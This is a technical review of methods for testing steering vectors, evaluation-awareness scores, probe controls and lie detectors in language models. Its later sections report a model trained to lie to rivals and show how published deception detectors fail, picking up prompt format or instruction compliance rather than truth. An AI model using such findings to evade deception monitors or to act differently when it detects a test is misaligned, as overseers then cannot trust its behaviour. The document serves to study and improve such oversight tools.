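A published comparison should give the score for every framing pair, not just the average, along with the full wording, the layers and tokens used, and the prompt format. Noël adds that it should include the score of a direction with no meaningful content, obtained by the same procedure. This matters because a score can be reliable simply because it reflects the format of the test items every time. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found this problem in standard classifiers.

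Limited compute is rarely a good reason to use only one prompt. Noël's main experiments, with 36 framing pairs on ten models, took about six hours on a single consumer graphics card.

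## Testing what a steering vector controls

Projecting texts onto a direction shows whether the direction separates them, and adding it to a running model shows whether it changes the output. A change of the expected kind doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept, although researchers often treat it as proof. For example, a vector meant to make a model more honest could raise its honesty score by making it choose the letter A more often, or by increasing its confidence in the answer it was already most likely to give.

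### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average but fail on many individual questions. Tan and colleagues calculated their steerability slope separately for each question in 40 datasets. In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on those questions. The slopes also depended on the answer letter. Steering worked better when the target answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when building the vectors, but a model can still respond to a balanced vector more strongly under one letter than the other.

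Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. When the prompt already contained the answer, they read the activation at the answer token. Other prompts opened with an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and for these they read the activation just before the answer. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

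All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. But about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends these experiments, Braun (2025) found that the share varied much less across prompt types, from 29% to 43%. The behaviour being steered therefore matters more than the wording of the training prompts.

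Vectors built from the same questions under different prompt types varied widely, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, because redrawing 200 or more questions under one prompt type gave cosines above 0.99. Braun suggests that part of the difference comes from where the activation is read, since choosing an answer letter and continuing after it require different computations.

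### What predicts a reliable vector

Two simple measurements on the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is how closely the individual pairs agree. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the target and reference activations for question $i$, and let $v$ be the mean of these differences. Because $v$ is their mean,

$$|v| = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|\cos\theta_i ,$$

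where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\delta_i$ and $v$. If the differences all have about the same length, their average cosine with $v$ is simply the length of $v$ divided by that length. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as $v$, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, which implies less than 0.25. Most of each difference there cancels out in the average.

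The other measurement is how well the two groups separate when projected onto the line through their means. Braun used the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. If the means are at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 gives a $d'$ of 1. For bell-shaped groups, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.76.

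Datasets with high agreement or a high $d'$ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it should work best when the same displacement would move most activations from one group to the other. Braun notes that the evidence is only correlational, and that a coherent representation of the behaviour could cause the high agreement, the high $d'$ and the better steering.

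Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found a correlation of −0.045 between vector separation and steering success. But they describe separation as the size of the mean difference, without dividing by the spread within each group. To measure success, they had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly the steered responses showed the trait, not how much steering had changed it, so a useless vector would score well for any trait the model already shows. Their result is a good reason to distrust vector length as a predictor, but it doesn't test $d'$ on free text.

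### Why different vectors can have similar effects

For a small intervention, the change in a logit difference is approximately $\alpha\,g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the direction to which that logit difference is most sensitive. Any part of $v$ perpendicular to $g$ has no effect. If $g = (1,0,0)$, the vectors $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$ have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.1.

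Braun interprets the seven vectors for each behaviour as different linear approximations of one underlying representation. They could equally well share a small component that influences the choice of answer but has little to do with the behaviour. The results for individual questions also suggest that the vectors are not interchangeable. For many pairs of prompt types, average effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across questions were much more mixed. The effects of the vectors built from five examples correlated negatively with those of several other types. Because the sensitivity $g$ changes from question to question, two vectors can have the same average effect but work on different questions.

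### Reassigning the answer letters

The shared component may be a preference for particular answer letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) test for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by building a vector with one assignment of letters to answers, then keeping the vector fixed while reassigning the letters.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The prompts used to build the vectors always assigned A to taboo, B to normal and C to expected. Gao and colleagues took the activation just before the answer, after the model had processed the options. The vector from taboo to expected could therefore contain both a difference in meaning and a tendency to output C rather than A.

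After reassigning the letters, they calculated two effects from the same steered run. The letter effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the target's original letter minus the change for the reference's original letter. The label effect makes the same comparison using the letters that now carry the target and reference labels. These are the averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length:

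| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the vector from taboo to expected should now raise A relative to B if it controls meaning. If it controls letters, it should still raise C relative to A, which moves the model from "expected" towards "normal". On average over the three pairs of labels, the letter comparison rose by 3.00, which multiplies the odds by about 20, while the label comparison fell by 0.33.

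A vector can have a negative label effect and still carry some meaning. Suppose a vector controlled only letters, raising the target's old letter by 1.5, lowering the reference's old letter by 1.5 and leaving the third alone. Under this reassignment, its letter effect would be 3 and its label effect −1.5 for every pair of labels. The observed label effect is higher, at −0.33, probably because the vector also has some control over meaning, which partly offsets its effect on letters. If the two influences simply add, their strengths are about 3.8 for letters and 1.6 for meaning in this row, and 3.4 and 0.8 in the third row. Letters therefore have the stronger influence in both rows, although the estimates are rough, since the first pair adds up to 5.3 rather than the 4.63 in the original format.

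Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect depended more on an option's place in the series (C, Z or 3) than on its row on the page. But the effect was much weaker with the new symbols. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

To find which part of the vector was responsible, they calculated, for many training prompts, the change to the activation that would most increase one letter's logit relative to another's. Most of these changes were captured by 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model. The steering vector's component inside those dimensions had 15.4% of the vector's squared norm but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector kept 1.0%. Since $\sqrt{0.154} \approx 0.39$, a component with a cosine of 0.39 to the full vector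 had almost the same effect, which helps to explain how Braun's dissimilar vectors could perform alike.

Some of this concentration is guaranteed. Gao and colleagues chose the dimensions for their influence on the letters, so the remainder could have little influence of its own, at least for small interventions. The more informative findings are that the result held at full strength on new prompts and that random vectors of the same length within those dimensions had almost no consistent effect on the letters. The remainder did not control meaning either. Its label effect, measured as a difference in probability, was 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the full vector.

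Steering vectors sometimes follow the labels rather than the letters. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average label effect was larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. This may be due to the layer rather than the dataset, because three of the four models used earlier layers there. On NormBank, too, the label effect was slightly larger halfway through the models, while the letter effect was larger in later layers. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger on average, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the labels under every reassignment. Being good at the task doesn't seem to explain this exception, since Gemma-2-9B also did the task well and followed letters the most.

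Averaging vectors made under each of the six assignments can reduce the problem. Across all combinations of labels, symbols and row orders, the letter effect was 0.58 larger than the label effect with the original vectors and 0.96 smaller with the averaged ones, though Mistral still followed letters slightly. In the original format, the averaged vectors gained less than the original ones (1.26 versus 4.62), so testing only that format would have wrongly favored the originals. When the model answered with the label words themselves, the averaged vectors gained more (3.91 versus 2.85).

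Passing a letter test does not guarantee an effect on free text. Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of truth) on two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector kept its multiple-choice effect when they swapped A and B, but it did not increase refusals in free text (−0.13 on a 10-point scale). The sycophancy vector failed on multiple choice but raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points. They used different steering strengths for the two formats, so only the signs of the effects are comparable.

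### A vector for a rival concept

Free text removes the answer letters, but a vector can still control something broader than its name suggests. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) studied vectors for two ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, where what matters is whether an act follows the right rule, and act utilitarianism, where what matters is how much welfare the act brings about. The target prompts defined one of these frameworks and asked the model to apply it to a dilemma. The reference prompts asked only for a decision and its reasons. The contrast therefore varies both whether the prompt requests an ethical framework and which framework it requests.

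Comparing the Kantian vector with a random vector cannot separate these, because a random vector contains no request for a framework. The competing-target test uses the utilitarian vector as the control instead, built by the same recipe against the same neutral reference. A judge scores every response for its use of both frameworks, from 0 to 1. The specificity of the vector $v_t$ for target $t$ is

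$$\text{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_r),$$

where $Y_t$ is the score for the target and $v_r$ is the rival's vector.

Suppose unsteered and randomly steered responses score 0.40 on both frameworks. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.60 and the utilitarian score to 0.58, and the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.59. The Kantian vector appears to add 0.20 to the Kantian score when compared with the random vector, but only 0.01 when compared with the utilitarian vector. Xu and Sun average the specificities of the two vectors because a stronger general effect in one vector tends to bias the two values in opposite directions.

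They also had to distinguish a negligible difference from one the experiment was too small to detect. They set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or about 0.083, and classed a vector pair as below that threshold only if its 95% upper bound was below it.

The geometry gives a reason to expect a small difference. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

$$v_K = s + d,\qquad v_U = s - d,\qquad s = \tfrac12(v_K+v_U),\qquad d = \tfrac12(v_K-v_U).$$

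If the vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, the specific part accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of the squared norm. Xu and Sun found that it accounted for 5% to 8%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90. Some similarity was inevitable, because a shared reference can produce a cosine of 0.5 between unrelated vectors. But the shared part aligned better with a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework than with a filler paragraph of the same length, which suggests that it mostly represents the request.

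Xu and Sun tested the vectors on eight new dilemmas in three models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Naming a framework in the prompt moved the two scores apart by 0.74 to 0.98. The steering vectors moved both scores in much the same way. The separation was below the threshold in all 18 combinations of model, recipe and strength, with upper bounds no higher than about 0.05. At the higher strength, 5% to 31% of vector pairs produced word-for-word identical responses.

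Part of this null result comes from weak steering. The main experiment added vectors at only a sixth to a half of their natural length, and most of the identical responses in Qwen were also identical to the unsteered response. But even at up to twice the natural length, the framework pairs achieved at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting did. Two pairs, both in the same model, passed the threshold, but the two vectors in each pair still moved the scores in the same direction, one further than the other.

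Another weakness is the judge, whose Kantian scores correlated with a second judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34, although both judges' scores led to the same classifications. A poor judge could miss a real difference between vectors, but the first judge easily told the prompted responses apart.

Some vectors do pass the test. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which shared much less of their direction than the ethical-framework vectors did. At twice its natural length, each moved responses towards its own tone, and the pair passed the threshold in all three models. For the ethical frameworks, steering with the specific part $d$ alone worked better than using either full vector. At higher strengths, $d$ separated the frameworks a quarter to four tenths as much as prompting did before the text deteriorated too much, while a random direction of similar length achieved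 at most an eighth. The models seem to represent the difference between the frameworks, but vectors built the usual way mostly capture the request the frameworks share.

The choice of rival vector determines what the test can detect. A utilitarian rival reveals whether the steering vector acts as a general request for ethical reasoning, but it would not reveal that the vector lengthens answers if the rival does too. For evaluation awareness, a useful rival might be a role-play vector, since tests and role-play can both make a situation seem artificial.

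### The model's own leaning

A vector can also reflect how likely the model already was to give each answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) define an answer's basin as all the continuations that lead to it, and the basin's mass as their total probability. If a model reaches the answer 12 by one method with probability 0.3 and by another with probability 0.2, the mass of that answer's basin is 0.5. They hypothesize that directions labelled as correctness, safety or social bias mostly follow these masses.

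One experiment compared two vectors, each built by subtracting the activation for a wrong answer from the activation for the correct one. One vector used 80 questions where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and the other used 80 where it strongly favoured the wrong answer. When projected onto two dimensions, the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, on datasets about science, social bias and safety. If they had represented correctness, they should have been similar, because the labels had the same meaning in both sets.

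A simple model shows what the reversal implies. Let $u$ be the contribution of correctness to the difference, and let $w$ be the contribution of one unit of the log ratio between the two masses. If the average log ratio is 2 in one set and −2 in the other, the vectors are

$$v_1 = u + 2w, \qquad v_2 = u - 2w .$$

The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions only if $u$ is short compared with $2w$. Averaging them recovers $u$, so someone building a steering vector can cancel the model's leaning by balancing the two kinds of question. The projection does not fully establish that $u$ is short, because a sizeable $u$ could lie mostly outside the two dimensions shown.

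Yu and colleagues found the same dependence in trained classifiers. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, classifiers trained on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer picked the correct answer less often than a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability. A classifier trained only to rank pairs of wrong answers by mass still picked the correct answer on 78.0% of new science questions in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50.0% for the baseline.

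The effect of a steering vector also depends on the test questions. Yu and colleagues added a fixed vector, pointing from wrong to correct answers, to Gemma-3-4B on new questions about bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong. This could explain why steering moved some answers in the wrong direction in earlier studies, although nobody has tested the two effects together.

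A more charitable reading of these results is that the direction represents what the model believes. A model that strongly favours a wrong answer presumably represents that answer as correct, so a belief direction would reverse in the same way. The experiments don't rule this out, but they do show that such a direction may not detect the errors a user most wants to catch, which are the ones the model is confident about. This reading is less convincing for a direction labelled "safety", because a model can prefer an answer without representing it as safe.

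### Which test to run first

The builder should check the training activations first, because these checks take little compute and may show that a new vector is needed. The builder should then freeze the vector, layer and strength before running the remaining tests.

| Step | If the vector passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure agreement between pairs and $d'$; compare vectors from questions where the model leans each way | The construction is coherent and does not simply follow the model's leaning | Balance the questions, or accept that one direction may not fit the concept |
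| 2. Steer new inputs in the original format and compare with random vectors of the same length | The vector moves this score, in this format, on the reported share of inputs | Make no claim of control |
| 3. Reassign letters, change symbols and use the label words | The effect follows meaning across the tested formats | Claim only an effect on the original format; average over assignments and retest |
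| 4. Compare with a rival's vector, scoring free text for both concepts | The vector controls the target more than that rival | Claim control of what the two share, if the difference is provably small |

Step 2 should come before the tests of meaning because if a vector has no effect, there is nothing to explain. A builder should report both the average effect and the share of inputs on which the vector shifts the model the wrong way, ideally split by answer letter and by the model's initial leaning. A vector that works on 70% of inputs may be useful for shifting a model's general behaviour, but not for guaranteeing how it handles a particular request.

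Step 3 applies only if the vector or its evaluation involves answer options. Before attributing a failure to the vector, the builder should check that the unsteered model can follow the new assignments. Gao and colleagues asked each model which symbol stood for which label, and the models passed in 62 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and symbols.

In step 4, prompting for each concept should separate the two scores. If it doesn't, the problem is probably the judge or the choice of rival, and the vectors' failure to separate the scores means little. If the interval for specificity includes both zero and the smallest useful difference, the test is inconclusive and needs more inputs. A clear pass applies only to the rivals tested.

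These steps concern steering, and a direction that steers well can still be a poor measure when used for projection. Someone who wants a score can adapt steps 3 and 4 without steering. They can project the same texts under each letter assignment and check that the scores keep their order, then calculate the AUROC for target texts against rival texts rather than neutral ones. If the AUROC is high against neutral texts but near 0.5 against rival texts, the score detects only what the two concepts share.

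## Comparing the score with one that carries no content

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 when a researcher tests one direction at one layer and has decided beforehand which class should score higher. Scores for evaluation awareness usually come from a more generous procedure, which reports the largest distance from 0.5, on either side, at any layer:

$$S = \max_{\ell}\,\big|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\big| .$$

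A direction with no meaning would still get a positive $S$, so a published value is hard to interpret without knowing the $S$ that such a direction would normally get.

### Why 0.5 is too low a bar

Using the distance from 0.5 means that a direction counts as a success even if it ranks ordinary requests above tests. The reason is that, as Manek points out, the method builds each direction from activations at an answer token but scores a text by averaging over nearly all its tokens, so the sign of the result has no fixed meaning. However, this also makes it easier for any layer to appear successful, because a ranking in either order counts.

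Picking the best layer makes an AUROC far from 0.5 more likely by chance. The stages_oversight benchmark has 200 items in each class. If the classes did not differ, each layer's AUROC would still vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of four independent layers would typically be 0.04 away from 0.5, and the best of 45 would be 0.07 away. Neighbouring layers are similar, so a model's effective number of independent layers is smaller than its layer count. Noël puts the effective number between 4.0 and 44.5 for the 15 models in the study that reported a power law.

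Real control directions do much better than this, because the two classes differ in form. The evaluation items in stages_oversight are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier using only which words each prompt contained, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items. With shuffled labels it reached 0.515, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. The most useful words included "choice" and "would" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other.

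Comparing that 0.993 with an evaluation-awareness score would be unfair, because the word classifier was trained on labelled benchmark items and the direction was not. But any direction even loosely related to format will separate these classes.

### What a random direction achieves

A direction drawn at random is usually related to format a little. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, $\Sigma$ the covariance of activations within a class, and $u$ a random direction of length 1 in a space with $D$ dimensions. On average, $u$ captures a share $1/D$ of any squared length and of the total variance $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$:

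$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta\cdot u)^2] = \frac{|\delta|^2}{D}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u^\top\Sigma u] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}.$$

Dividing the first average by the second cancels $D$ and gives the expected square of $d'$, the index that Braun used for steering vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}[d'^2] \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

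where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt2$ appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference has twice the variance of either one.

Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the classes differ by one standard deviation along a single dimension, the ratio is 1/1000 and a random direction scores about 0.51. If they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation along every dimension, the ratio is 62.5/1000 and a random direction scores 0.57. Differences in format are closer to the second case because they affect many dimensions. Noël found that the measured ratio was roughly 100 to 1,000 times $1/D$.

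The formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël observed 0.599. These averages ignore sign, because a random direction and its reverse are equally likely and their AUROCs would otherwise average exactly 0.5. The formula predicts the rough size of the effect but not differences between models. The ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 across models, while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605.

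Noël suggests two reasons. The formula assumes both classes have the same spread, which is unlikely for multiple-choice questions and free-form requests, and the variance at one layer may not represent the layer where the maximum occurs. Another possible reason is that a few directions often account for most of the variance in a language model's activations. These directions inflate $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, but a typical random direction captures less than the average share of their variance, so it separates the classes better than the formula predicts.

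### Building a control direction

A more informative control changes only the labels that give the original direction its meaning. For a direction built from pairs of prompts, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each pair $i$, take the difference $a_i - b_i$ between the target and reference activations at every layer.
2. Draw a random sign $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, for each pair, and average: $d(s) = \frac1n\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$. Use the same signs at every layer.
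3. Score the test items with $d(s)$, keeping the prompts, token averaging and layer rule of the original, and record $S$.
4. Repeat with new signs. Noël did this 200 times. The mean of the results is the floor.
5. Subtract the floor from the original score and divide by the standard deviation of the control scores.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score is 0.211. In one prompt format, the controls averaged 0.148, and the published score was 2.07 standard deviations above their average. Scores that come from a maximum have a skewed distribution, so the share of controls that scored at least as high as the original is also worth reporting.

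Flipping signs keeps each pair together. If the researcher instead shuffled the labels freely, differences between questions would no longer cancel, and the control would test a different method from the published one.

Sign flips work badly when the pairs are very consistent, however. Write each difference as a shared part $v$ plus a remainder $\varepsilon_i$. The control is then

$$d(s) = \bar s\,v + \frac1n\sum_i s_i\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

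where $\bar s$ is the average sign. Both terms shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so adding pairs does not remove $v$ from the control. The typical cosine between the control and $v$ is about the same as the cosine between one pair's difference and $v$. That cosine is low for the contrast set Manek used, which is harmless. For Noël's own framing pairs it is almost 1, so sign flips would give almost the original direction or its reverse, and $S$ treats those two alike. A builder should therefore check the cosine between the controls and the original before relying on this test.

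Noël used random directions as a second control, each correlated at 0.89 with the previous layer's, as the real directions were. Without that correlation, the controls' maximum across layers would come from too many independent values.

Control directions adapt an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), in which Hewitt and Liang asked whether a trained classifier finds grammatical information in activations or just learns the task. They gave every distinct word a random label and trained a second classifier to predict those labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random labels. A difference-in-means direction never learns from the test labels, so the concern is that the same construction would have scored well with any labels, rather than that it is too powerful a learner.

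What a control can rule out depends on which structure it preserves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses classifiers to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early positions work more often, so a classifier could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real classifiers still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

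A high control score does not always discredit a method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on random word labels for a method that had scored as selective on other tests. Activations contain the identity of the word, so a method that extracts this information well can learn each word's label.

### Results for evaluation awareness and refusal

Noël applied the sign-flip control to Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released notebook contains two prompt formats, which Noël calls the system and user renderings, and no record of which one produced the published numbers, so Noël ran the control in both. In these eight comparisons, the floor was between 70% and 116% of the published score.

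At a threshold of two standard deviations above the floor, one of the four models passed in the system format and two others passed in the user format. Qwen2.5-0.5B passed in one format but was 0.18 standard deviations above the floor in the other, where the controls averaged 0.206. No model passed in both formats. If all the published numbers came from a single format, one model passed if it was the system format and two passed if it was the user format, but the released files don't show which format was used.

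The clearest failure is Qwen2.5-7B, whose published score of 0.190 was below both floors (0.220 and 0.203). Noël also had the most trouble reproducing this model's score, with a discrepancy of 0.019 compared with at most 0.002 for the others.

These floors come from one test set and one way of building directions, but they are a reason for caution about other results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models it studied, and concludes that all of them distinguish evaluation from deployment internally. That may well be true, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.7 needs its own control before it counts as evidence, because control directions on stages_oversight reached the equivalent of 0.65 to 0.72.

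Noël repeated the comparison for refusal, using harmful and harmless instructions. The words in the prompts again separated the classes at 0.993. Across refusal and evaluation awareness, only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept were at least two standard deviations above their floor. But the median was 1.8 standard deviations above the floor, and it should have been near zero if the labels made no difference. Most of the directions therefore probably contain something specific to their labels, although the evidence is convincing for only a few of them individually.

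The refusal results also have a ceiling effect. The real directions had AUROCs near 1, so $S$ was close to its maximum of 0.5. If the controls average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect direction can score only one standard deviation above their mean. A refusal direction that fails this comparison may still be useful, since Marshall and colleagues controlled refusal by steering along directions of this kind.

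Correcting for the floor does not make models comparable either. When Noël converted the scores of seven models to standard deviations above the floor, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484, so the corrected scores distinguish models more reliably. But the four Qwen2.5 models averaged +0.85, +0.68, −0.36 and −0.28, which puts two of them below the floor and the other two less than one standard deviation above it.

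### Two published claims, reanalysed

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* claims that awareness grows with model size. Scoring each model by its best layer could produce such a trend by itself, since a model with more independent layers has more chances to get a high score. Noël estimated this advantage for each of the 15 models and subtracted it. The advantage made up 30% of the reported score for the median model but hardly grew with size (a correlation of 0.146), so the correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

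Noël counts this claim as surviving, but the correction was the weaker of the two available. It accounts for choosing the best layer but not for the difference in format between the classes. The sign-flip control would require the contrast prompts and new activations from models of up to 70 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.561 also leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, and with 15 models a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.83. That interval is compatible with a real trend but too wide to forecast larger models.

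Two of the released per-layer score files also have their layer and item axes in the opposite order from the rest. Scoring these files as stored reproduces the published figure, but swapping their axes first does not. The sign of the published relationship with size depends on which order is correct. Noël does not say which was intended, and wrote to both groups of researchers about it.

The main analysis also leaves out the Qwen models. Chaudhary and colleagues found that these models did not show the expected increase with size and peaked in late layers, and they cited reports that Qwen had been trained on benchmark data. Excluding a family that breaks the trend makes the trend look more regular. Noël suggests testing the contamination explanation by checking whether the effect appears under any wording, as it should if contamination is a property of the model. The small Qwen models outscored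 the large ones in 18 of the 36 crossed framing pairs.

Manek looked for contamination directly. No model came close to reproducing the rest of a benchmark question when given the first 60%. The benchmark text was also harder for all 11 models to predict than a comparison set, by factors of 1.18 to 6.31, whereas memorised text should be easier. The second result is weaker than it looks because the two sets differ in format, as Noël notes. Neither test supports simple memorisation, but they don't rule out broader exposure to writing about AI evaluations.

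Manek's main claim is that the layer with the strongest signal moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen 2.5, the signal peaks near the last layer in the 1.5B and 3B models and near the first in the 14B and 32B models. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the evaluation context as a general property of the prompt, available before more specific processing begins.

The peak can move a long way when the curve is nearly flat. If layer 3 has an AUROC of 0.750 and layer 27 has 0.748, changing a few test items could move the peak from one to the other. When Noël resampled the items, the peak ranged over 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the worst. Noël concludes that the peak's position cannot establish a shift with model size, although one may exist.

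This seems right for small differences in depth, but less certain for the largest ones. A move from one end of the model to the other is well beyond the median range, and at least one model had the same peak in every resample. Chaudhary and colleagues independently found the peak of Qwen-2.5-32B at layer 2, as Manek did, but both studies used the same contrast questions and test items, so their agreement does not show that the peak would stay there with new ones. Publishing the full distribution of peaks for each model would help test the claim, which would stand if the large models peak early in nearly every resample and the small ones peak late.

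### When truth and compliance coincide

A control direction can show that the labels mattered, but not that they represented what the researcher intended. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A classifier trained only on these trials could be detecting either one, and its training data can't be used to tell which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

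On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the classifier's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time, the classifier's AUROC was 0.994 for the prescribed answer and 0.006 for the truth. The low AUROC for the truth therefore does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

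Ignoring sign would hide the problem completely. An AUROC of 0.006 is 0.494 away from 0.5, so $S$ would be nearly perfect and far above almost any floor.

Jayabahu repaired the classifier by training it on ally and rival trials together, labelling both with the true bit. The AUROC on the same held-out activations rose to 1.000 in all three training runs. Random letter codes for the two answers, redrawn on every trial, also kept the truth separate from any particular output letter. However, the repaired classifier had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

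The repair also needs labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that has never been caught deceiving. And because the prompt states the bit, the classifier may only be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu tested this by having an instructed Gemma-2-9B infer the bit from a comparison of two numbers. The repaired classifier stayed at chance through layer 16 and then reached 1.000, so at least in that test it was not copying a prompt token.

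Retraining the classifier for each condition can create a similar illusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts. Classifiers retrained on the ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a fixed classifier trained on a separate prompt had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from the classifier rather than the model. For one prompt, the retrained and fixed classifiers were both 100% accurate on ally trials but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

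A fixed classifier is not always better than a retrained one. In the reward-trained Gemma model, directions fixed on the version that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while retrained directions reached 1.000. Reporting both scores makes it easier to see where a difference comes from.

### Lie detectors under role-play

The same kind of confusion affects published lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered factual questions either as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

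In the original data, true answers always follow an assistant prompt and false answers always follow a character prompt, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version that placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make a false answer more probable. In the belief test, the system prompt gives the character a private false belief. In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, for example by using round brackets instead of square ones, and the wrong answer follows it.

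These are the AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier detectors and the repaired one:

| Training data for the detector | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
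| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers (repaired) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier detectors scored below 0.5 on the compliance test. The eighth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on the original prompts and scored 0.000 on the belief test. Ordinary training data rarely separates telling the truth from complying with instructions, so a detector can learn to detect compliance without anyone noticing.

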